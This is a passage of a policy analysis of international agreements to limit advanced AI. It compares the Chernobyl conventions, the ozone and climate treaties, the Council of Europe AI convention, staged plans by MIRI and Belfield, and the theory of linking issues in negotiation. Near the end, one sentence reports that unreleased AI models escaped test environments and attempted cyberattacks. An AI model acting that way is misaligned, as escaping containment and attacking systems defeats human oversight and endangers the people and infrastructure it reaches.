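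On 21 May the board of the IAEA decided to have government experts draft agreements on early warning and emergency help. The experts met in Vienna that summer and finished both texts in about four weeks. They could build on voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on the same two subjects in 1984 and 1985. The agency's members adopted both conventions at a special session on 24–26 September, five months after the accident.

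The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Three consented on the day it opened for signature, and it entered into force 30 days later, on 27 October 1986, six months after the Chernobyl accident. A treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves was not adopted until 1994.

| Convention | Adopted | In force | What parties must do |
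|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification | September 1986 | October 1986 | Warn other states that a release of radiation may affect |
| Assistance | September 1986 | February 1987 | Cooperate in providing emergency help, within the limits of what each can offer |
| Nuclear Safety | June 1994 | October 1996 | Regulate civil nuclear power plants and submit reports for other parties to review |

Because the agreement came quickly, countries downwind soon had the legal right to a warning that they had lacked in April. A government loses little by promising to report an accident that its neighbours would detect anyway. States that wanted nuclear power also needed to restore confidence in it. According to the IAEA's record of the special session, Indonesia's delegate said that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake.

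The two 1986 conventions dealt with what happens after a nuclear accident and did not require anyone to make reactors safer. The last reactor at Chernobyl kept running until December 2000. The duty to warn covered accidents at reactors, waste sites and similar facilities, but let states decide whether to report other accidents, including those with nuclear weapons. Several states wanted a duty to report every nuclear accident that mattered for radiation safety. The special session's resolution, published by the IAEA, only took note of their statements, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily.

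The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, was fairly mild. It covers only civil power plants on land, and its parties explain their safety measures to one another at regular review meetings. It sets no detailed technical standards and provides for no inspectors or penalties. If governments had insisted in 1986 on settling warning, assistance and reactor safety together, they might have waited years for the duty to warn and still got a weak safety treaty. They might also have won stronger safety rules than they did in 1994, because the public was frightened in the months after the Chernobyl explosion. The dates alone do not show which outcome was more likely.

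The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles the notification convention. It should help the two governments manage an accident that has already begun, but it does nothing to make accidents less likely. Chernobyl supports adopting such a measure quickly, though it gives little reason to expect that a rule on prevention will follow soon.

### Gaps and duplicated work

Separate agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. These spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the protocol added to the warming that a separate climate treaty was meant to limit. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016, almost thirty years after the protocol. AI agreements could conflict in a similar way. A protocol to keep advanced models away from criminals might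 lead developers to guard their systems more closely, which could make it harder for foreign inspectors to check whether those systems stay within an agreed limit on what they can do.

Separate agreements may also leave some dangers uncovered. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, Security Council discussions, and consultations on military AI led by the Netherlands and South Korea. It calls these efforts "mostly disjointed and reactive". Even with this many forums, there may be none responsible for AI that improves itself, for example.

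Each additional forum takes money and time. Cihon and colleagues describe "treaty congestion" in environmental policy, where hundreds of agreements each have their own meetings, reports and staff. Every AI body would also need machine learning experts, who are scarce and expensive. Rich countries can send delegates to every forum, but poorer countries and campaign groups have to choose. This weakens the claim that separate agreements bring the right people together, because some of them may not be able to afford to attend.

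Powerful states can also move a subject to whichever forum suits them. Developed countries did this with intellectual property. They resisted handling it in a UN trade body where developing countries had more influence, and pushed it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then into the World Trade Organization (WTO), over developing countries' protests. Campaigners can use the same tactic, as supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty did. But Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most of the successful moves, so a system of many forums probably helps the strongest states most.

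Separate agreements sometimes combine. A general tariff agreement and many regional and bilateral trade deals eventually merged into the WTO, though this took decades. In January 2020, Cihon and colleagues expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being. They recommended watching whether the various bodies contradicted one another, coordinated their work and filled gaps. They thought a well-designed single body covering a coherent set of issues could work better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse. Watching was sensible advice when the most dangerous systems seemed distant, but governments now have much less time for it.

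### When only the easy limits pass

The most serious objection to starting with the easiest limits is that governments may never reach the difficult ones. A limit is often easy to adopt because it requires states to give up little that they want. A government could agree to a hotline, a rule on terrorists and a statement about nuclear launch, and still be free to build whatever AI it likes. Each easy agreement also uses up a concession that negotiators might have traded for a harder limit.

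Supporters can reply that this objection compares separate agreements with a comprehensive treaty that nobody is offering. The analysts who expected little from the September summit blamed the two leaders' lack of interest in slowing down, which a differently designed treaty would not have changed. Cihon and colleagues similarly argue that centralisation may solve the wrong problem if the real obstacle is rivalry between states. Countries that lead technologically in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare have broadly opposed binding limits on them, and a new institution would not remove their reasons for doing so. Under those conditions, a modest agreement can still be worth having. Participants in a discussion reported in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* saw openings for reducing nuclear risk even though an arms control treaty between the United States and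 China might not be imminent.

This reply is persuasive for dangers that a modest agreement reduces, such as a misread incident between two nuclear powers. It is much less persuasive for a danger that only a limit that is difficult to agree on would address. For example, ten agreements on other subjects would not stop a developer from building a system that nobody can control.

However, governments that pursue separate agreements do not have to start with the easiest. They could begin with the most urgent limit, or open talks on an easy and a hard one at the same time in different forums. A coalition that began with the most urgent limit would still be free to choose its members and forum, but it would give up the early success that attracts many diplomats to the easiest-first approach.

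## Framework treaties and staged plans

A framework treaty is a middle route between one comprehensive treaty and separate agreements. Governments first agree on an aim and a procedure, then add limits by protocol or in planned stages. The best evidence of how this works is from two environmental treaties that began in much the same way. Under the ozone treaty, industrialised countries almost completely stopped making the main ozone-depleting chemicals within eleven years. After more than thirty years of climate negotiations, countries still set their own targets.

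### How a framework treaty works

The founding convention limits very little. It sets up a secretariat, usually requires members to share research, and creates a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the member states. The conference can adopt protocols, which contain the actual limits. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a state that joined the convention can still refuse it.

The parties to a protocol in force may have two ways to change it. An amendment can add new subjects but normally binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment tightens a limit already in the protocol and binds every party without new ratification. Adjustment clauses are rare because governments seldom agree in advance to be bound by a vote they might lose.

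### From Vienna to Montreal

In the mid-1970s the chemists Sherry Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could deplete the ozone layer. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that governments were not yet sure enough of the science to accept specific limits, so they committed to research instead. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments already had a treaty and a place to negotiate, and they adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

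The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) would only have halved CFC use by the late 1990s. Its parties tightened it twice in the next five years. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a later version that includes the changes, requires industrialised countries to end CFC use by 1996, except where the parties agree it is essential.

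| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in industrialised countries, as a share of 1986 consumption |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The 1987 text made this kind of tightening easier. The parties had to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and expert panels had to meet before each review. If the parties could not reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority could adopt it, as long as its members accounted for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals. The new limit would bind all parties, normally six months after official notice.

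The parties have not needed to force an adjustment through by vote, but a government that held out knew that the others could outvote it. They adopted the London cuts on 29 June 1990, and the cuts took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). At the same meeting, the parties adopted an amendment to cover more chemicals. The amendment needed ratifications and did not enter into force until August 1992.

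Under the original text, the 50 per cent cut would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, so governments that wanted a weaker limit would have needed that majority.

The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Within a year of its entry into force, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption. Members could exempt a non-member from the import ban if it obeyed the limits and reported its data, so the penalty fell on countries that wanted to keep trading without making any cuts.

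Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. In London, richer countries also agreed to pay into a fund to help them switch, and China and India joined the treaty within two years. Developing countries gained more power over later adjustments. An adjustment now needs two thirds of all votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, which replaces the rule about half of consumption.

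Every country has ratified both ozone treaties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) states that the ozone layer is expected to recover around the middle of this century.

### From Rio to Paris

The UN climate convention, which governments signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, has the same basic parts as the Vienna Convention. Its aim is to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would dangerously disturb the climate. Industrialised countries agreed to try to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but the wording was too loose to enforce.

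In 1995 the parties decided that this was inadequate and opened talks on a protocol. Under the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, industrialised countries took on binding targets for 2008 to 2012 that averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any agreement of this kind, and the United States never ratified it. The protocol entered into force in February 2005. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving. The parties adopted a second round of targets in 2012, but ratified them so slowly that they took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

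The Paris Agreement of December 2015 covers nearly every country but lets each one choose its own target. A party must submit a new target every five years but has no legal duty to achieve it. New targets were due in February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs by September. The United States has left the agreement, rejoined it and left again.

The Paris Agreement improved on the Kyoto Protocol by including the large developing countries, but it gave up binding emissions limits to do so. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone added members and tightened their limits at the same time.

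### Why the ozone limits tightened faster

The rules were part of the reason. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so their conference works by consensus. They had no adjustment procedure that could impose tighter Kyoto targets on an unwilling party, and neither Kyoto nor Paris restricts trade with countries that stay out.

But the ozone problem was much easier to solve. The few companies that made most CFCs could sell substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would far exceed the cost of the switch. A government that loses a vote on refrigerants will probably accept the result, but one that loses a vote on greenhouse gases may withdraw from the treaty because the decision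 affects its energy supply.

A later ozone negotiation helps separate the effect of a treaty's rules from the difficulty of the problem. The parties agreed to bring HFCs, the climate-warming substitutes for CFCs, under the Montreal Protocol only in 2016, seven years after island states first proposed it. They had the same secretariat, fund and expert panels as before, but they needed an amendment to add a new group of chemicals, and some hot countries doubted that the alternatives would work well in their air conditioners. They settled on a gradual reduction instead of a ban. Good rules seem to help, but they do not produce fast results when members find a limit burdensome.

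Advanced AI, like CFCs, has a concentrated supply chain, so members of an AI treaty could deny chips to outsiders much as members of the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members. The bigger problem is that refrigerator makers could switch to a different coolant, but no harmless substitute would give a government the military advantage it expects from more capable AI. A red line against AI help with biological weapons looks more promising, because a company can try to block dangerous answers and still sell the model for everything else.

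### A framework with optional limits

Countries can join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) by accepting only two of its five protocols, which can bring in a reluctant military power early. The United States joined in 1995 by accepting the protocols on mines and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect. It accepted the other three, on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosives left behind after a war, in 2009. If membership had required all five, the United States might not have joined until then.

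The CCW has no equivalent of the ozone adjustments, and its members adopt new protocols by consensus. In 2011, after several years of talks, they failed to agree on a cluster munitions protocol. Many of the states that objected had already joined a stricter ban outside the CCW and thought the draft too weak. A consensus rule therefore lets states that want stricter terms block a compromise as easily as those that oppose new limits.

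### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. Its parties must ensure that AI systems are used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each government decides whether any particular use needs a ban. According to the preamble, further instruments may supplement the convention, but no clause requires the parties to negotiate one.

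Most of the red lines under discussion would be hard to add, because the convention leaves out so much:

- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law.
- It does not cover national defence at all. The Council of Europe's own founding statute puts defence outside the organisation's work.
- It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
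- Governments can choose how to deal with risks from private companies. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

Nuclear launch decisions, military autonomous weapons and much of the work that could lead to superintelligence therefore fall outside the convention. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the convention's principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them effectively.

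These exemptions have not led to quick ratification. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and one ratification, by the European Union in May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and no EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, the three will have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

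The United States signed the convention on the first day but has not ratified it. China took no part in the drafting, so it cannot sign. It could join only after the convention enters into force and with the consent of every party. Any party can also block an amendment. The convention may still be useful for protecting civil rights, but its scope, membership and amendment rule make it a poor base for the strictest limits.

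### AI plans in stages

Some researchers have outlined a sequence of steps without drafting a framework treaty. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a six-stage route to its full set of limits. MIRI calls the route "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

1. The United States and China declare that they will avoid certain uses of AI and will not be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They start tracking chips and researching verification.
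2. They set up secure communication channels and give each other notice of large training runs. Each year they also exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and the location of their data centres.
3. They lead negotiations on the full limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. They and other states put the agreement into force.
5. Governments direct their efforts toward the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
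6. If they solve these problems, they allow its development under continued supervision.

The early steps would help negotiators, because by the third stage each government would know more about the other's data centres and inspectors would have had some practice. But neither country would have accepted a cap on training, and the plan has no date or event that would make them start negotiating one. They could stop after the second stage, with a good hotline but no limit on what they build.

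MIRI is much more specific about what would happen after the treaty took effect. Authorities would monitor every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalent chips from the first day. They would extend monitoring to clusters above 1,000 chips by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The largest clusters are the most urgent because, under MIRI's assumptions, 100,000 chips could complete a banned training run in under three hours. Most chips are also in a few large sites, so inspectors would be monitoring the majority long before they had found every cluster.

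The plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) begins with national laws. Companies would first have to notify their government of the largest training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission. Reports on how data centres are used could also develop into inspections.

Belfield proposes that an international agency grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which would start with shared tests and move on to common safeguards, monitoring and trial inspections. A separate agreement would then stop countries without certified rules from importing the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would eventually run the largest training projects together.

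Access to chips gives companies and governments a reason to take part at each stage, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did. Belfield also expects that institutions, once they exist, will create pressure to close loopholes and bring in free riders. The plan has already suffered a setback, since Trump rescinded the Biden executive order that was among its first steps. A government can adopt national rules quickly because no other government has to agree, but it can also repeal them without other governments' consent.

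Belfield says the plan may take years or decades and assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. If better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made huge data centres less important, the case for the plan would be much weaker. That could happen before the later stages begin.

### How the limits would end

Most people who propose a limit on AI development expect states to lift it eventually, and a government may hesitate to sign without knowing when. Finke separates conditions for relaxing a limit, such as raising a cap on training, from conditions for ending the agreement. None of the nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties in his survey states what its parties must achieve before the treaty ends. Their provisions on ending mostly cover how a dissatisfied state may leave.

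Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them. The more accurate conditions tend to be harder to verify. Anyone can check whether a fixed end date has passed, but it could pass without AI having become safer. Progress in safety research would be a better guide, although experts may disagree about how much progress is enough. A period without AI accidents is fairly easy to confirm, but it would be weak evidence that more powerful systems are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

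Finke's recommendation borrows from the Vienna Convention, whose negotiators put off limits on ozone-depleting chemicals until they knew more. Finke thinks AI moves too fast to put off limits, so he would cap AI training at once and settle the terms for lifting the cap later. A new organisation would have five years to propose those terms, and the parties would have to approve them. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

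Finke's plan deals with the weakest point in the MIRI pathway by putting the demanding limit first, but the cap ends unless the parties agree to keep it. A government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal and wait for the cap to expire. Developers who expected this could prepare for the end date, a risk Finke warns of with any fixed time limit. He suggests that one way to avoid deadlock might be to move to the next phase once a chosen group of signatories agrees.

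Finke would also let a state leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly catching up. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, so that inspectors have time to remove or disable the departing state's chip clusters. A short notice period makes the agreement easier to sign but gives the other parties less time to respond to a withdrawal. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had joined.

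### What to settle at the start

A framework treaty has to be broad enough to cover the limits its supporters want to add later. The Vienna Convention covered anything that might harm the ozone layer, so negotiators could move straight on to limiting CFCs. A coalition that accepted the Council of Europe's exemption for defence would have to renegotiate that exemption before it could add a limit on autonomous weapons.

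Treaty deadlines need to have consequences if the parties fail to act. The MIRI draft calls for a review conference every three years, but a conference can end without a decision. MIRI notes that states have never formally amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, even though both allow it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol paired its reviews with a cut in CFCs that would take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it. An AI treaty could similarly lower a cap on training on a fixed date unless the parties vote to keep it unchanged.

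Negotiators could also tie a stricter limit to an event, such as a test showing that a model can do most AI research without human help. This would suit a fast-moving technology better than a date several years away. But the parties would have to agree in advance on the test and who runs it, and developers would have a reason to hide their models' ability.

The ozone treaty's voting rules are harder to apply to AI. The United States and China are unlikely to let other states tighten limits on their most advanced systems. They might be more willing to accept a version of the original ozone formula, requiring a two-thirds majority that includes states which together hold at least half of the members' AI computing power. That would probably let the United States block any change on its own, but it would stop a government with few chips from doing so. Automatic limits could reduce how often members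 need to vote.

The trade rules and the help for poorer members should also be in place early, because they give states a reason to join before the limits become strict. Each of these provisions makes the founding text harder to negotiate. Governments readily sign framework conventions that contain few commitments, but a text with automatic cuts, binding votes and a ban on selling chips to outsiders would contain many. Its supporters would need much of the political will that a comprehensive treaty requires, though they could set the exact level of some limits later.

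## When combining issues helps a negotiation and when it blocks one

Governments have to choose which limits to bargain over together, whether they are writing one treaty, a framework or a series of agreements. Adding an issue can turn a deal that one state would refuse into one that every state accepts, but adding another issue can undo that agreement. Economists and political scientists have studied both effects since the 1970s, mostly in negotiations over trade, alliances and pollution.

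### Exchanging concessions

When two people trade goods, each gives up something the other values more. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, applied this idea to bargaining between countries. They argued that linking issues could produce agreements that benefit both sides, although they observed that in most well-known cases a government was trying to use its power in one area to get its way in another.

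Suppose states A and B are considering two limits on AI. Limit X would cap training, and A would lose from it because it has the leading developers. Limit Y would restrict autonomous drones, which would hurt B because it has the best ones. Each number is how much better or worse off a state would be than with no agreement.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | −2 | +5 |
| Y alone | +4 | −1 |
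| X and Y together | +2 | +4 |

State A would refuse limit X on its own, and state B would refuse limit Y on its own. Both would accept the pair because each gains more from the limit it wants than it loses from the other. If B lost 6 from Y instead of 1, the pair would leave B worse off, and B would refuse it too.

Rivals can also make this kind of exchange. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that in a crisis, linking two issues can sometimes create a deal that both sides prefer to conflict when no such deal exists on either issue alone. Here too, the two sides have to disagree about which issue matters more.

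### One issue or one state too many

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treats the list of issues and parties as something negotiators can change to get a better result. Adding an issue may create, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

Suppose B asks to add limit Z, which would cost A 3 and give B 1. The three limits together would leave A with −1, so A would refuse them. B could compensate A, but any payment that won A's consent would leave B with less than the +4 it would get without Z. B should therefore drop Z. But B does not know A's true costs, and A has a reason to exaggerate them. If B thinks Z costs A only 1, it may insist on all three limits and end up with none.

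If a third state, C, loses 1 on X and gains nothing on Y, it can block the original pair of limits under a consensus rule, even though the deal is worth 6 to A and B together. B could pay C 2 and still come out 2 ahead, or the negotiators could add an issue on which C gains. However, other states might then invent objections to get paid. A and B could also go ahead without C. That may be fine if C has no AI industry, but not if C makes the machines that produce advanced chips.

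Negotiating a package quickly gets harder as the number of issues grows. Negotiators could combine the six areas raised in the Global Call's workshops into 63 packages, even before discussing how strict each limit should be. Sebenius warns that complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the effort of bargaining can all undermine a promising package.

### Offers, threats and shared subjects

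Governments sometimes link issues by offering a reward. When President Barack Obama wanted to close the American prison at Guantánamo Bay, American diplomats told Slovenia that it should take a prisoner if it wanted a meeting with the president. The exchange never happened. The political scientist James Morrow has pointed out that the other side may also read an offer as a sign of weakness and wait for a better one.

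A government can also threaten to withhold something, though it may have reasons not to even when it could. Richard Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports, and tied the issue to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Japan accepted a deal it disliked. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea competed with the American textile industry in a similar way, and Nixon had similar leverage over them, but he refused to link textiles to security in those cases.

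Other links between issues come from their subject matter. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, argued that governments redefine what counts as one issue as their knowledge and goals change. For example, once scientists had shown that some substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals warmed the climate, officials had a reason to consider ozone loss and climate change together, regardless of anyone's bargaining position.

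Haas thought the Law of the Sea negotiators had combined their issues too early, because the issues had little in common except the sea. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) calls this view "really wrong". Haas's objection could also apply to some lists of AI red lines. A rule on nuclear launch and a ban on superintelligence both concern software, but they involve different experts and inspections. A cap on training and a limit on research into better algorithms are much more closely connected, because progress on algorithms weakens the cap.

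### Holding an issue hostage

Suppose a hotline for AI incidents would be worth 3 to A and 1 to B. They could agree on it immediately, but B refuses to sign unless A also accepts the training cap, which is worth -2 to A and 5 to B. If A gives in, it gets 1 instead of 3, and B gets 6 instead of 1. If A refuses, neither country gets the hotline, so B is risking a gain of 1 for a chance to gain 5 more.

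Tollison and Willett saw this use of power in most of the well-known cases. It works best for a state that cares less than the others about the issue it is blocking, but it fails easily. A would lose by accepting the combination if the hotline were worth only 1 to it, and both states would then go without something they wanted.

Governments link security talks to other disputes. In July 2024, China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

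In a package deal, a state can hold up agreement on any issue because of a dispute over another. Separate negotiations give some protection against this. A state can still refuse a hotline in one forum because of a dispute in another, but it has to explain why it will not sign something it supports, and other states may be able to proceed without it. This protection is weakest between the United States and China, because neither can replace the other with a more willing partner.

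### Keeping both halves of the bargain

If A makes a concession this year in return for B's support on another agreement next year, B may change its mind after getting what it wanted. Putting both concessions in one text, or in two treaties that depend on each other, largely solves this problem because the concessions take effect together.

Linkage can also make cheating less attractive, an effect Giancarlo Spagnolo analysed in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*. A state will usually keep an agreement if it would lose more from the agreement's collapse than it could gain by cheating. For some agreements, the loss would be much larger than the gain, and linking them to a weaker agreement lets states use the excess to deter cheating on that one too.

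| | Gain from cheating | Loss if the agreement collapses | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Training limit | 5 | 3 | No |
| Both, if cheating on either ends both | 6 | 9 | Yes |

In this example, the training limit holds only because a state that broke it would also lose the warnings. The other state has to be willing to stop exchanging warnings as punishment, although that would hurt it too. Two nuclear powers might reasonably decide that a hotline is too valuable to suspend, in which case the threat of suspending it can't enforce any other commitment.

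Spagnolo's conclusion changes when the value of one agreement depends on the other. If two agreements do much the same job, losing both at once is especially damaging, so linking them strengthens enforcement. If each is worth little without the other, a state that breaks one has already destroyed most of the value of both, and linking them can make enforcement harder. Limits on computing and on algorithms seem closer to the second case. That is a good reason to bring them into force together, but negotiators should not expect the link alone to discourage cheating. Spagnolo suggests that governments may do better to hand such issues to separate independent agencies.

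Requiring states to accept a whole package can also change who joins. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2001) models countries that trade with one another and share pollution. Forcing them to join agreements on both subjects could help cooperation, make no difference, or undermine it, depending on the conditions. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) gives one reason it could undermine cooperation. Linking a popular agreement to one that countries would rather leave to others may bring more members into the second but drive some away from the first. A chip-trading club that required its members to accept limits on AI would face this trade-off.

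### Evidence from farm trade and alliances

In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), Christina Davis examined American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. Farmers in both places had strong lobbies that resisted imports, which made concessions difficult. Davis found that farm trade opened more when the negotiations tied agriculture to other goods. Manufacturers who wanted to sell more abroad then had a reason to press their own governments for concessions on farming.

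Davis inferred how much linkage there was from the institution in which the talks took place, rather than from individual offers. Broad trade rounds give negotiators more to exchange than talks about beef alone, but other features of these institutions, such as their rules for settling disputes, could also explain part of the difference.

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) also suggests that adding issues to an agreement can win it votes at home. Lee, in *Electoral logics of trade coalitions*, recounts that NAFTA passed in the United States after the Clinton administration negotiated side agreements on labour and the environment. Lee thinks NAFTA shows both the potential and the limits of this method, because opposition remained strong. An AI treaty would need the votes of two thirds of American senators, so its supporters might look for similar additions, though each one could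 also lose them votes.

Poast (2012) looked for more direct evidence in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, which combines a database of alliance treaties with new data on European alliance negotiations that ended without a treaty. Most collections of treaties leave out failed negotiations, which makes it impossible to tell whether a tactic used in the successful ones made any difference. Poast chose alliances partly because governments can easily negotiate them without discussing trade, so a trade provision is likely to be a deliberate link. He then used matching to compare negotiations in which someone offered trade cooperation with negotiations that had no such offer but were similar in other measured respects.

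Between 1860 and 1945, the offers substantially increased the chance of agreement, by 36 percentage points according to the dissertation behind this research, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. Poast also studied buffer states, which lie between two recent enemies and struggle to find reliable allies. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and fewer betrayals by their partners than those in other alliances.

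Trade offers had no such benefit between 1815 and 1859, when they were worth less to governments. This fits the theory, since a concession that the other side doesn't value gives it no reason to agree. The offers even seemed to reduce the chance of agreement, although there were too few negotiations in this period to be confident.

The 36-point figure may be too high. Historians may have recorded a smaller share of the offers made in failed talks than in successful ones, which would make offers look more effective than they were. Governments may also have discussed trade only when an alliance already looked likely, and matching can correct for this only if the data include the signs that made it look likely.

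Both bodies of research offer little direct evidence about limits on weapons. Trading partners both get richer from a good agreement, and allies usually want each other to be strong, but rivals negotiating over arms worry that any gain for the other side is a loss for them. Cheating on a tariff is also easy to detect because exporters notice when customs officers charge too much, whereas a hidden training run may go unnoticed outside the building.

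The nuclear agreement with Iran is a closer comparison. Before the agreement, Sebenius and Singh wrote in *International Security* that through at least the autumn of 2012, Iran's leaders probably preferred no deal to any deal on offer. They concluded that better negotiating tactics would not help and that other governments had to make refusal worse for Iran and agreement more valuable. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Economic pressure can evidently help to secure an arms limit, but the limit may last only as long as both sides keep to the exchange.

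### A threat to slow China down

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI, after unreleased models had escaped from test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) responded with a plan to bring China into such a slowdown. They argue that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten to "throttle" China, holding back its AI progress, unless both countries slow down.

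Their earlier writing put more emphasis on shared interests. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) called international collaboration the rational American response after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones in reasoning. The two arguments are compatible, but they rely on different facts. A race looks pointless if China can keep up with the United States, while throttling is a serious threat only if the United States can stop China from keeping up.

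For the threat to work, the two governments have to rank the outcomes in a particular order. These numbers are only an illustration:

| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The race continues as before | 0 | 0 |
| The United States throttles China | +1 | −4 |
| Both countries slow down | +3 | −1 |

China would refuse a joint slowdown if the alternative were the present race, because it would lose 1. It would accept if it expected the United States to throttle it otherwise, because losing 1 is better than losing 4. If China could retaliate so that throttling gave the United States −1 instead of +1, the United States would no longer want to carry out its threat, and China could ignore it. The threat would also fail if the United States valued throttling at +4, because it would then prefer throttling to the deal, and China would have no reason to agree if it expected to be throttled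 either way.

### Whether China should believe it

The United States seems able to hurt Chinese developers in the short run. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that a lack of computing power constrains Chinese AI companies, especially startups. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two American policies. The more commercial policy would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through large US cloud providers. The stricter one would stop smuggling and unregulated rentals and withdraw licences for sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's more capable chips. The table shows the ratio of computing power in the United States to the computing power Chinese companies could use.

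| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More commercial access | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement of export controls makes a very large difference by 2030 if Chinese chip factories do badly, but only raises the American computing advantage from threefold to fivefold if they do well. The United States would therefore be wise to use the threat soon, and China can build more chip factories instead of accepting a deal. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to pursue AI because they deepen its dependence on scarce resources. The gap in results is also smaller than the gap in computing. Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, despite the much larger American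 supply of chips.

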